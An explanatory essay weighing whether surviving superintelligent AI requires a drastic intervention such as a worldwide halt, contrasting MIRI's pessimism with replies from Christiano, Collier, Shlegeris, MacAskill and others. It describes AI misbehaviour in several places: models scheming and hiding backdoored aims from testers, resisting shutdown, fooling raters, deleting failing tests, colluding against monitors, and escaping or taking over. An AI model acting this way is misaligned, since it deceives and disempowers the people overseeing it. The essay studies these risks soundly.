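# Whether surviving superintelligent AI requires drastic intervention or unusual luck

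## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought and planning. Nobody has built it yet. The leading AI companies aim to build machines that can do anything a human can do, and a number of researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Many of them worry that it could cause an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future.

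People who take the worry seriously disagree about what would prevent the catastrophe. Some think ordinary measures, such as safety research inside companies and government regulation, will not be enough, and that humanity will survive only through a drastic step or great luck. Others think ordinary measures have a fair chance of working. Other people doubt that the danger will arise at all.

### The claim as an argument

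The pessimists' reasoning runs as follows:

1. On the present course, someone will build superintelligence with methods much like today's.
2. Ordinary safety work and regulation will probably fail to make it safe.
3. An unsafe superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Survival therefore requires either a drastic intervention or a favourable long-tail outcome.

A drastic intervention stops or controls the building of superintelligence by means far outside normal policy or business practice. The usual example is an enforced worldwide halt. A favourable long-tail outcome is a way for events to go well that is improbable under the speaker's own best model.

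Given those definitions, line 4 follows almost automatically. Suppose a pessimist gives ordinary safety work a 5% chance of success, and it succeeds. Humanity has then survived by ordinary means, but this also counts as a long-tail outcome because the pessimist thought it improbable. The disagreement is therefore over the premises, especially the word "probably" in line 2, with little to dispute in the conclusion itself.

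*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the whole case in compact form. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on the technical side of the question for two decades. It expects AI to quickly surpass human ability, pursue goals persistently, have the wrong goals, and win any resulting conflict with humans. It calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what goes into making it. MIRI thinks domestic oversight in the United States, copied by a few close allies, would fall short.

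### What "requires" and "probability" can mean here

Taken strictly, the claim is that humanity cannot survive superintelligent AI without a drastic step or a miracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, come close to this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." In a sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer accepts the thesis but would put "probably" before "dies".

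That one word changes what would count against the claim. A single sound route to survival by ordinary means would refute the strict version. The weaker version compares the chance of survival with the drastic step to the chance without it. If a halt raised that chance from 60% to 90%, it would be well worth having, but few people would call it necessary. If it raised the chance from 1% to 50%, "necessary" would be a fair description for practical purposes. MIRI uses both forms in the same essay. In one sentence, it claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Elsewhere, its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. The second form is more useful to argue with because it leaves some room, though not much, for events to go well.

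It is also a conditional estimate, and people often drop the condition when they repeat such figures. One researcher might see a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Her colleague might think it 90% likely that someone will build it and 50% likely that this ends in catastrophe. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 45%, but they disagree about how likely superintelligence is, how dangerous it would be, and whether better safety research has much hope of helping.

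Some forecasts have conditions that already assume the outcome. "Catastrophe is nearly certain if policy proves inadequate" is close to a definition, because "inadequate" here roughly means "fails to prevent catastrophe". Changing the condition to "if governments pass no new laws" makes the claim a real forecast, and one that is far more open to dispute.

The outcome Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is the literal death of everyone. Someone could expect AI systems to take control of the world and still expect most people to live, for instance because systems with messy, partly human values might care slightly about the humans around them. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both outcomes, so a person's probability estimate for it can be well above their estimate for extinction.

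### Alignment, takeoff and deep uncertainty

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its makers intended, or at least goals that do not lead it to harm humanity. Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment because, as MIRI points out, a system can give the approved answers on an ethics test without holding the values they express. Researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental difficulty, because developers train neural networks by rewarding behaviour and have no method for installing a particular goal or checking that it is there. The essay's analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped humans reproduce, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and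 fat, which stopped serving them well once they invented junk food.

Aligning one system would not end the danger. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and that ideas spread. If one careful company builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, less careful groups will reuse its methods, as will governments with a different notion of "safe". Nielsen particularly worries that a superintelligence might discover easy recipes for mass destruction for anyone who asked. On this view, ordinary safety work has to succeed for every superintelligence anyone ever builds.

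Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give people some years with AI systems about as good as human researchers. They could use those systems for safety research, and they might see accidents that serve as warnings. A fast takeoff would leave almost no time for either. As an example of speed, MIRI cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Go may be a poor guide, because in chess, programming and essay writing, machines were useful or competent for years while the best humans could still beat them. Pessimists reply that even a slow takeoff ends with a system strong enough to overpower its makers, who could have tested their safety methods only on weaker systems.

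Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the list of possible outcomes. An insurer pricing house fires has thousands of past fires and a settled definition of a fire to work from, but people forecasting superintelligence have nothing comparable. This uncertainty does not make the chances even. MIRI compares that inference to saying that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning because it either wins or loses. Nielsen thinks "probability of doom" is a misleading concept because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. He has heard staff at AI companies quote such numbers as though their own decisions had no bearing on them. His objection applies most strongly to overall probabilities, since a conditional estimate, such as one of what happens if companies carry on as they are, makes the assumed choice explicit.

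### Three broad answers

The most pessimistic answer is that humanity will survive superintelligent AI only through a drastic step or a miracle. People who hold this view think alignment is extremely hard and expect more money or effort to help little. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. The people in charge would have to pick out those experts from many others who have reasons to oversell their ideas. MIRI thinks the technical work could easily take several generations. It does not expect the world to have that long, so it wants governments to halt development to allow time for the work.

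Others answer that ordinary efforts plus moderate luck may be enough. They think the difficulty of alignment is unknown and may not be extreme. Companies might solve much of it because customers want products that do what they are told, and many partial measures could add up. They can also take some comfort from history. Nielsen recalls growing up with dire predictions about the ozone hole and overpopulation, and watching people deal with much of the danger in ways that few had foreseen. He sees a kind of hubris in pessimists who treat "I don't know of a solution" as "there is no solution". He had expected similar progress to make the worry about AI obsolete, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse.

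The remaining answer is that extremely powerful AI will not come, or will not be dangerous if it does. Scientific barriers might stop it. Nielsen himself lists reasons why intelligence alone may not be enough for rapid discovery. Some problems are hard for any thinker, some need expensive equipment, and some depend on facts that only experiments can reveal, such as the fact that human cells use DNA. These are better reasons to expect a slower superintelligence than to expect none. No known law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones, as Lawfare reports in its summary of the book's case. Those who expect powerful AI to be harmless sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the principle fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the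 weaker one than by trading with it, and gives the example of horses, which humans stopped keeping in large numbers after the car arrived.

### The logistic success curve

Much of the disagreement between the pessimists and the moderates is about how effort changes the probability of success. The natural unit here is odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 1% is 1 to 99. The logistic success curve assumes that effort multiplies the odds, whereas people usually expect it to add percentage points. The curve plots probability against effort, measured as the natural log of the odds. It is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle.

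Say that some research programme doubles the odds of survival. What it achieves depends on the starting point:

| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

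Climbing from 1% to even odds takes nearly seven doublings in a row.

Yudkowsky set out the idea in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, about a fictional start-up that builds trading drones and neglects their security. An investor hopes that some good advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds are more like a million to one against. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started at 15%, she adds, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%, which would mean improving the odds about 2.4 times or 23 times. Yudkowsky later applied the curve to humanity's chances. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes him as saying that doubling them would only take them "from 0%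 to 0%".

The curve helps explain why people who agree about what a measure does can disagree about whether it is worth taking. A drastic step that multiplied the odds of survival by a hundred would raise a pessimist's estimate of the chance of survival from 1% to about 50%, and a moderate's from 50% to about 99%, a gain of about 49 percentage points for each. They differ in how much they would gain from the ordinary research programme described above, which would give the moderate a third of that increase and the pessimist about a fiftieth.

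Attitudes to failure differ in the same way. If a drastic step backfires and halves the odds of survival, someone who started at 50% drops to 33%, while someone who started at 1% drops to 0.5%. The same gamble can therefore look reckless to the moderate and nearly harmless to the pessimist. This reasoning depends on the 1% estimate being right, and Ladish, who accepts long odds for the sake of argument, insists that they don't justify carrying out bad plans.

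Effort may not multiply the odds. That assumption is plausible when success depends on many things going right together, but less plausible when a single decision, such as a treaty, could change the chance sharply. People may also be unsure what the true chance of success is. If someone thinks 1% and 50% are equally likely to be the true chance, their average estimate is about 25%. Doubling the odds in both cases raises that average by nearly 9 points, almost all of it from the 50% case, in which the pessimists are wrong. So a person can find the pessimists quite credible and still have good reason to value ordinary work.

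### Why the evidence is indirect

The answer therefore depends on the starting estimate, which nobody can calculate from past cases because the event has never happened. People instead rely on theory about how goal-directed systems behave, surveys of experts, earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technologies, experiments on current AI systems, and a growing number of real incidents.

The experiments are the most concrete of these and show the difficulty well. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions in training kept them hidden during evaluations. This shows that a model can conceal an aim from its testers, but not how often models acquire such aims without anyone planting them. A weak system with no real chance of seizing power may also behave differently from a strong one that has the chance. MIRI concludes that no amount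 of testing in safe conditions could show a superintelligence to be friendly. A moderate can accept that safe tests never remove all the risk and still ask why lessons from weaker systems should fail to carry over more often than they succeed, and neither side can run the test that would decide this.

Nielsen contrasts this with physics, where experiments confirmed time dilation, an idea that once seemed outlandish, so firmly that serious physicists no longer debate it. Experts on AI remain far apart, and he traces part of the gap to what he calls persuasion paradoxes. The most convincing argument for the danger would be a detailed, workable route to extinction, but publishing one would help to create the danger. Any route that a human can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence. And a strong enough argument for the risk would lead people to act and so avert it. These obstacles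 exist whether or not the fear is well founded, so a lack of proof is weak evidence for either side. Because of the last obstacle, the disagreement could continue even if governments halted development and no catastrophe came. The pessimists would credit the halt, and the sceptics could say that there had never been a danger.

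## Arguments that ordinary safety efforts will fail

Most of the pessimistic case appears in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 points explaining why he saw so little hope. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Earlier in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky had announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

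Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, but that nobody is on course to find methods that work before the first serious failure kills everyone. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also asks for less than many critics assume. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any outcome with survivors as a success. He does not require proof of safety or an AI with exactly human values.

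Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the now-standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, replied in detail the same year. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano accepts that AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that no plan available at the time was especially likely to work without a lot of revision, but he rejects Yudkowsky's near certainty.

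MIRI's essay *The Problem* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both from 2025, restate most of the 2022 list for general readers. The book's argument depends less on AI improving very suddenly, and both works look to governments to prevent disaster, whereas the list looked to a single aligned AI.

### No ceiling at human ability

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that passed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to study. MIRI adds some physical reasons. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution had no such easy way to enlarge the brain. (MIRI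 blames the width of the birth canal, which is a weak example because human brains do most of their growing after birth.)

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance at that rate, because experiments take time, just as a car that went a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It still expects such a nation to beat humanity, for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

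Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually be wildly superhuman and that little will slow its progress at human level. But he doubts Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI secretly designs microscopic machines, gets an unwitting person to assemble the first of them, and kills everyone at once. Christiano says that by the time any AI can do this, other AI systems will already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He also thinks an AI would struggle to hide its abilities until it was ready, because developers keep training for impressive results, and that training would weed out systems that held back. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how much people will see and learn before AI becomes wildly superhuman.

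### Rewarding good behaviour need not produce good goals

A superintelligence threatens humans only if it pursues something that conflicts with their survival. MIRI argues that persistent goals come with the ability to finish long and difficult projects. Plans keep going wrong, so an AI that completes a year-long project has to keep finding new ways to reach its target. People who try to switch it off or give it a different target are then in its way. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates anyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to take control of resources because this would likewise help it reach its target.

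Developers would therefore need to give the AI the right goals, and their main tool is rewarding good behaviour. Yudkowsky sees several problems with this. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns exactly what they reward will learn the mistakes too. An AI can also earn high ratings by fooling the raters or seizing control of the ratings. And training corrects false beliefs better than wrong goals, because it penalises the wrong predictions that false beliefs cause, while a goal that happens to match the intended one during training produces no errors to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour.

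One fallback is to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down even if its goals are wrong, a property researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since an AI with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if it is shut down. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one.

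Another fallback is to look inside the system for dangerous plans. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what was going on inside large neural networks, and in a 2025 essay MIRI acknowledged only some real progress since then. If developers train an AI until even a good detector stops finding dangerous thoughts, they are partly training it to have dangerous thoughts that the detector misses.

Christiano accepts much of this, including that training an AI for reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that a capable AI could behave well in training for many different underlying reasons. But he thinks evolution, which Yudkowsky uses to show how training goes wrong, is a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better one. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he expects the results would quite likely be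 friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones then ran the breeding programme with care, he thinks this might keep working far beyond current human abilities. He also thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and, in his view, MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

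Rob Bensinger, the main writer of *The Problem*, defends the evolution analogy on narrower grounds in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He says the analogy illustrates how loosely the target of training is connected to what a mind wants once it has become much smarter, and was never meant to show that engineers will fail because evolution failed. He thinks the behaviour of current systems shows the same thing. Developers work hard to keep a model within limits, but the limits break when users switch to Portuguese. He takes this as a sign that developers are patching symptoms, and he expects the patches to look convincing but fail when they matter.

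Clara Collier (2025) reads the record of current systems differently in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She points out that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, and that when they misbehave their motives are seldom alien. Chatbots that flatter users into dependence, for example, do so because flattery keeps people using the product. She also notes that the book uses "Sydney", the Bing chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of AI growing in strange ways, without mentioning that developers have since made such open hostility very rare. She accepts the book's point that the techniques which fixed Sydney may not work on much more capable systems, but objects that it treats current AI's bad behavior as evidence while dismissing its good behavior as irrelevant.

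That complaint has some force, but a chatbot with the wrong goals could also have good manners, as Christiano accepts. His breeding analogy has a similar limit. It gives some reason to expect training to produce well-behaved systems at around human level, and perhaps well above it, but much less reason to expect the same of a system that could overpower its trainers.

### The first attempt at which failure is fatal

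Yudkowsky argues that at some stage, people will run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. It might be able to break out onto the internet and hire people to build things for it, or to improve itself until it can. People can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure at that stage to learn from it. Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

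In the online supplement to their book, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the two periods Before and After. Developers have to align the AI Before it can kill them, and the alignment has to carry over to After. The pessimists give several reasons why it may not:

- Training cannot include the dangerous situation itself. Developers can't let an AI kill them, mark that down as an error, and try again.
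- Some problems appear late. An AI has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers deliberately. If deception is typical in when it first appears, Yudkowsky reasons, about half of all the problems of superintelligence will appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding them.
- The AI's own choices change. MIRI compares safe testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game, while they know you are watching.

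The reviewer thinks the book divides Before from After too sharply, because AI improves continuously and the book assumes a threshold without arguing for one. Christiano makes the more precise criticism that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and set standards, which they cannot yet meet, for understanding a network. He worries that nothing forces companies to do this work, because they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder but affects the scientific problem less.

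He also answers the argument about late problems. Researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, but if they solve it, they can study the other problems in an AI that is no longer hiding them. So the problems that come after deception add less to the difficulty than Yudkowsky's estimate of one half suggests.

Christiano's distinction shows which premises the conclusion depends on. If AI keeps improving past human level and can end up with the wrong goals, then almost by definition some system will be the first that could kill everyone. That alone doesn't make death likely. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials stand for the book's title), Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, defends the book by comparing the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers spotted late. There would be only one real chance to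 do it, but decades of earlier spaceflight would still help. The comparison shows that people can have useful experience even if they get only one attempt. The case for near-certain death therefore needs the further premise that what people learn from weaker systems will not be enough.

When Yudkowsky argued about this online with critics of *The Problem*, he compared AI to a dragon being raised in a city. However much experience its keepers have with the baby, he argued, their lessons must apply correctly the first time to an adult that can burn the city down, and it makes little difference whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that a difference between the test and the real thing doesn't show that the test will mislead, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He said that anyone predicting failure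 has to explain what about the new conditions would make the old lessons fail.

Yudkowsky answered that a great many things change at once. If there are two dozen such changes, and researchers see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, that leaves six that nobody has prepared for. He doubts that even two thirds of the solutions people devised in safe conditions would work the first time it counted, and he thinks two thirds would be too few.

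If every safeguard has to hold, the chance of overall success can be low even when each one is reliable. Twenty-four independent safeguards that each have a 95% chance of working will all work only 29% of the time, or 79% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Engineers usually avoid this problem by building systems in which a single failure is not fatal. That approach can work if the AI is not trying to defeat the safeguards, because several imperfect ones can cover for each other. But an AI that is trying to defeat them can look for gaps they share. MIRI assumes the AI will try, and adds that a superintelligence could prepare many ways of taking over at the same time and would need only one to work.

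The strongest reason to expect old lessons to fail is that the AI may be acting against its developers. Shlegeris agrees that this would make the change of conditions frightening. An AI that is waiting for its chance will behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so developers learn almost nothing from the tests. He thinks the change is much less worrying if the AI has no such plan. The danger therefore depends partly on whether developers can detect or prevent such plans in weaker systems. The faster AI improves, the less time they would have to try.

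### What a gradual takeoff changes

In the pessimists' older picture, an AI repeatedly improves its own design, which soon produces a single system that no one can resist. Lessons from the AI of a month earlier might then be nearly worthless. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought fast gains in ability were likely and might break many safeguards at once. He pointed out that humans acquired most of their technology, including contraception, in a burst at the very end of a 50,000-year period, so they stopped serving evolution's "goal" only after becoming highly capable.

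Christiano thinks it more likely that AI systems will improve AI by doing the sort of research humans do, and will gradually get better at it. Developers would then keep training as ability rises. Each generation would be only somewhat more capable than the last, so they would never have to apply a weak system's safety methods directly to a vastly stronger one. This is the most direct way to weaken the first-attempt premise. There would still be a first system whose failure would be fatal, but it would closely resemble systems that people had already studied.

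Collier thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she argues, people will have more than one chance. She was surprised that Yudkowsky and Soares give a fast takeoff only two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. Harms replied that they left it out because the argument does not depend on it. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until after humanity has lost control. Collier answered that she had put the point too strongly, but that the story still makes little sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

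Harms is right that gradual progress still leads to a first system capable of taking over, and that failed attempts by weaker systems would not amount to experience with one that could succeed. But Collier needs only the more modest claim that experience with weaker systems improves humanity's chances. Harms himself says that a long period with less dangerous AI would help, though he denies that it would make the problem easy.

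Bensinger uses an analogy to explain why a gradual takeoff might help very little. A ruler says that his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is large enough for a coup, and loyalty tests from before that day give little evidence of what the general will do afterward. Bensinger thinks a gradual takeoff would help about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

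The comparison assumes that the general already wants power or will come to want it. Shlegeris's reply to the dragon argument also applies here. Scheming, meaning pretending to be aligned while waiting for a chance to act, is probably easier than taking over the world. If so, weaker systems will start to scheme before any can take over, and developers can work on the problem then. He sees no particular reason why methods that prevent scheming should suddenly fail when an AI becomes strong enough to take over. An AI with a 10% chance of success might also act early if it expected a stronger rival soon, and a failed attempt would warn people.

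Yudkowsky answered that developers' methods were already failing in ordinary use and nobody was stopping. His example was an Anthropic model that deleted software tests it could not pass instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris said he would be somewhat reassured if developers found methods that worked well against that kind of cheating and kept working as AI slowly improved to the point of replacing AI researchers. He would then expect the methods to survive another tenfold increase in effective computing power. That depends on developers advancing slowly and checking that their methods still work, and Yudkowsky does not expect them to do either.

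The pessimists also do not expect warnings to solve the problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any clear disaster will almost certainly come from an AI much less capable than the kind they fear, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to respond.

How gradual the takeoff will be is uncertain. Bensinger notes that in 2018 Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. Christiano counts a takeoff as fast if the world economy doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years, so his estimates include takeoffs in which no AI leaps ahead overnight.

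### Whether human-level AI could do the work

Christiano expects real help from the near-human AI systems that a gradual takeoff would provide. He thinks AI will be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. So the feedback loop that pessimists fear would shorten the time left before superintelligence, but people and their AI systems could do more safety work in that time.

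One participant in the online discussion of *The Problem* estimated that three years with AI at about human level would make a takeover about a third as likely. That would lower the risk from 90%, MIRI's figure without an aggressive policy response, to 30%. The estimate is one person's judgement, but it suggests that much of the disagreement could depend on this period, which the essay does not discuss.

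The pessimists think AI help with alignment research would be worth very little. Asked how much alignment progress humans and AI that isn't superhuman could make in a race to superintelligence, Bensinger says "basically none." He thinks current researchers mostly patch particular kinds of misbehaviour, and that doing better would require a new understanding of how intelligence works. An AI too limited to notice that its own goals differ from its makers' is probably too limited to supply that understanding. A more capable AI might, but its makers would have to trust it. Yudkowsky adds that people can check an AI's plan by foreseeing all its effects only if the AI is weaker than they are in that field, in which case they didn't need it, and that otherwise the AI can deceive them.

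Christiano replies that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. That is true of mathematical proofs and faster chips, but less clearly true of alignment, because people most need to check whether a method will keep working once an AI could defeat them, and they can't test that safely. AI help could still be useful for the parts that people can check, such as finding flaws in a proposal, building experiments or explaining what a network is doing. Christiano says that such help does not make the problem go away, but it does seem enough to make "basically none" a strong claim. Bensinger supports that claim mainly with his impression of how alignment research has gone so far.

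The philosopher William MacAskill pressed this point in an exchange with Bensinger. Defenders of the book say its claim is that current alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident even of that, since the claim has to cover work that people do with the help of near-human AI, and in any extra time they gain by controlling unaligned systems or making deals with them. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year. He gives a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance. He describes the overall risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and wants people to try many partial measures at once, including ways to slow the acceleration.

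Bensinger's reply is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. He argues that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, so even the moderates' estimates should lead them to call loudly for a halt. That is a good argument for caution, but it does not make the 90% estimate more likely to be right. Other readers saw the same gap in the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reviewer calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, but remains unpersuaded because it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

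### One careful laboratory is not enough

Like Nielsen, Yudkowsky expects that if a careful company stops because it finds its most advanced AI too dangerous to use, less careful groups will catch up. He guessed in 2022 that two years after one group could destroy the world, five more would be able to. He argues that building only weak, safe AI would not help either, because it would not stop a less careful company from ending the world six months later. He concluded that the first careful group to have a sufficiently powerful AI would have to use it for a pivotal act, one large action that stops everyone else.

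Christiano agrees that persuading the whole world not to build powerful AI would be very hard, since that kind of international cooperation has often failed when less was at stake. But he does not think safety requires a single decisive act. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, giving skeptics convincing demonstrations of the risk, and taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow explosively.

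The two also disagree about whether AI systems could keep each other in check. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humans out, and the book says a takeover could just as well involve thousands of AI systems as one. Christiano thinks developers need not depend on the systems wanting to oppose each other. They could train one AI to find convincing faults in another's proposals, and keep only the versions that do it well. Yudkowsky answers that capable enough systems would understand the arrangement and make a deal with each other. Christiano thinks that is a fair worry about the distant future, but that early systems will be too messy to reason reliably about each other's code.

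The pessimists' conclusion about restraint has changed since 2022. Yudkowsky wrote then that if all the leading developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He treated this as a reason to look for other approaches. In 2025 MIRI and the book called for roughly that kind of worldwide stop. The technical argument has stayed much the same. Collier counts this against it, because the AI systems Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 were hand-coded and worked quite differently from modern neural networks, yet he draws the same conclusions about both.

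The case against relying on AI companies rests partly on their record. OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after its leader Jan Leike and others resigned. Leike accused the company of denying safety work the resources it needed. Bensinger recalls that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and companies then rushed to connect their strongest systems to the internet. Christiano's list of agreements includes the view that many alignment projects avoid the hardest problems.

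This record concerns how responsibly companies behave, while the technical arguments concern the science, and the two problems could call for different remedies. Yudkowsky grants that if the optimists are right about the science and wrong only about company behavior, a couple of extra years for testing might be enough, and would be much less of a burden than a worldwide shutdown. He asks for the shutdown because he does not believe Anthropic or any other company could solve the problem with two more years.

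## Arguments about what a drastic intervention would have to do

Even if one developer is careful, others can still build an unaligned superintelligence. A drastic intervention would have to stop all of them, including any who start years later. The proposals range from a single company's AI destroying its rivals' hardware to a ban that most of the world's governments enforce together. Each would give somebody a great deal of power, so a large part of the argument is about who should hold it.

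### A single authority

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. Any of these could solve problems that separate states may never solve, such as dangerous arms races.

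The obvious worry is that a singleton could be a bad one. When a state ruins its economy today, some of its people leave, its rivals overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. A singleton would have no rivals, and Bostrom thinks good enough surveillance could make it last forever. He also warns that trying to create one by force would be risky if other powers could fight back. Even so, he thought it more likely than not that Earth would eventually have one.

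Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers whether the first project to build a superintelligence could turn its lead into a singleton. The project would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Domination may be harder than destruction because it might require safety from every existing or future attack, as *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out.

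In an online discussion of the idea led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

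Christiano, who also took part, doubted that a small AI project could easily dominate the world. He calculated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought somebody would probably confiscate its assets. But if change were very abrupt, and AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Whether one project could act alone therefore depends on how fast takeoff is and how much it surprises everyone else.

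A project with that much power might also decline to use it out of caution, just as most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold humans back in such a position would not affect an AI. If he is right, an aligned AI might carry out an intervention that its makers were too cautious to attempt, but an unaligned AI would lack that caution too.

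### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more general reason why the world might need stronger government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people, and governments couldn't remove all the glass and metal in time. He thinks humanity avoided this because nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, which nobody knew in advance.

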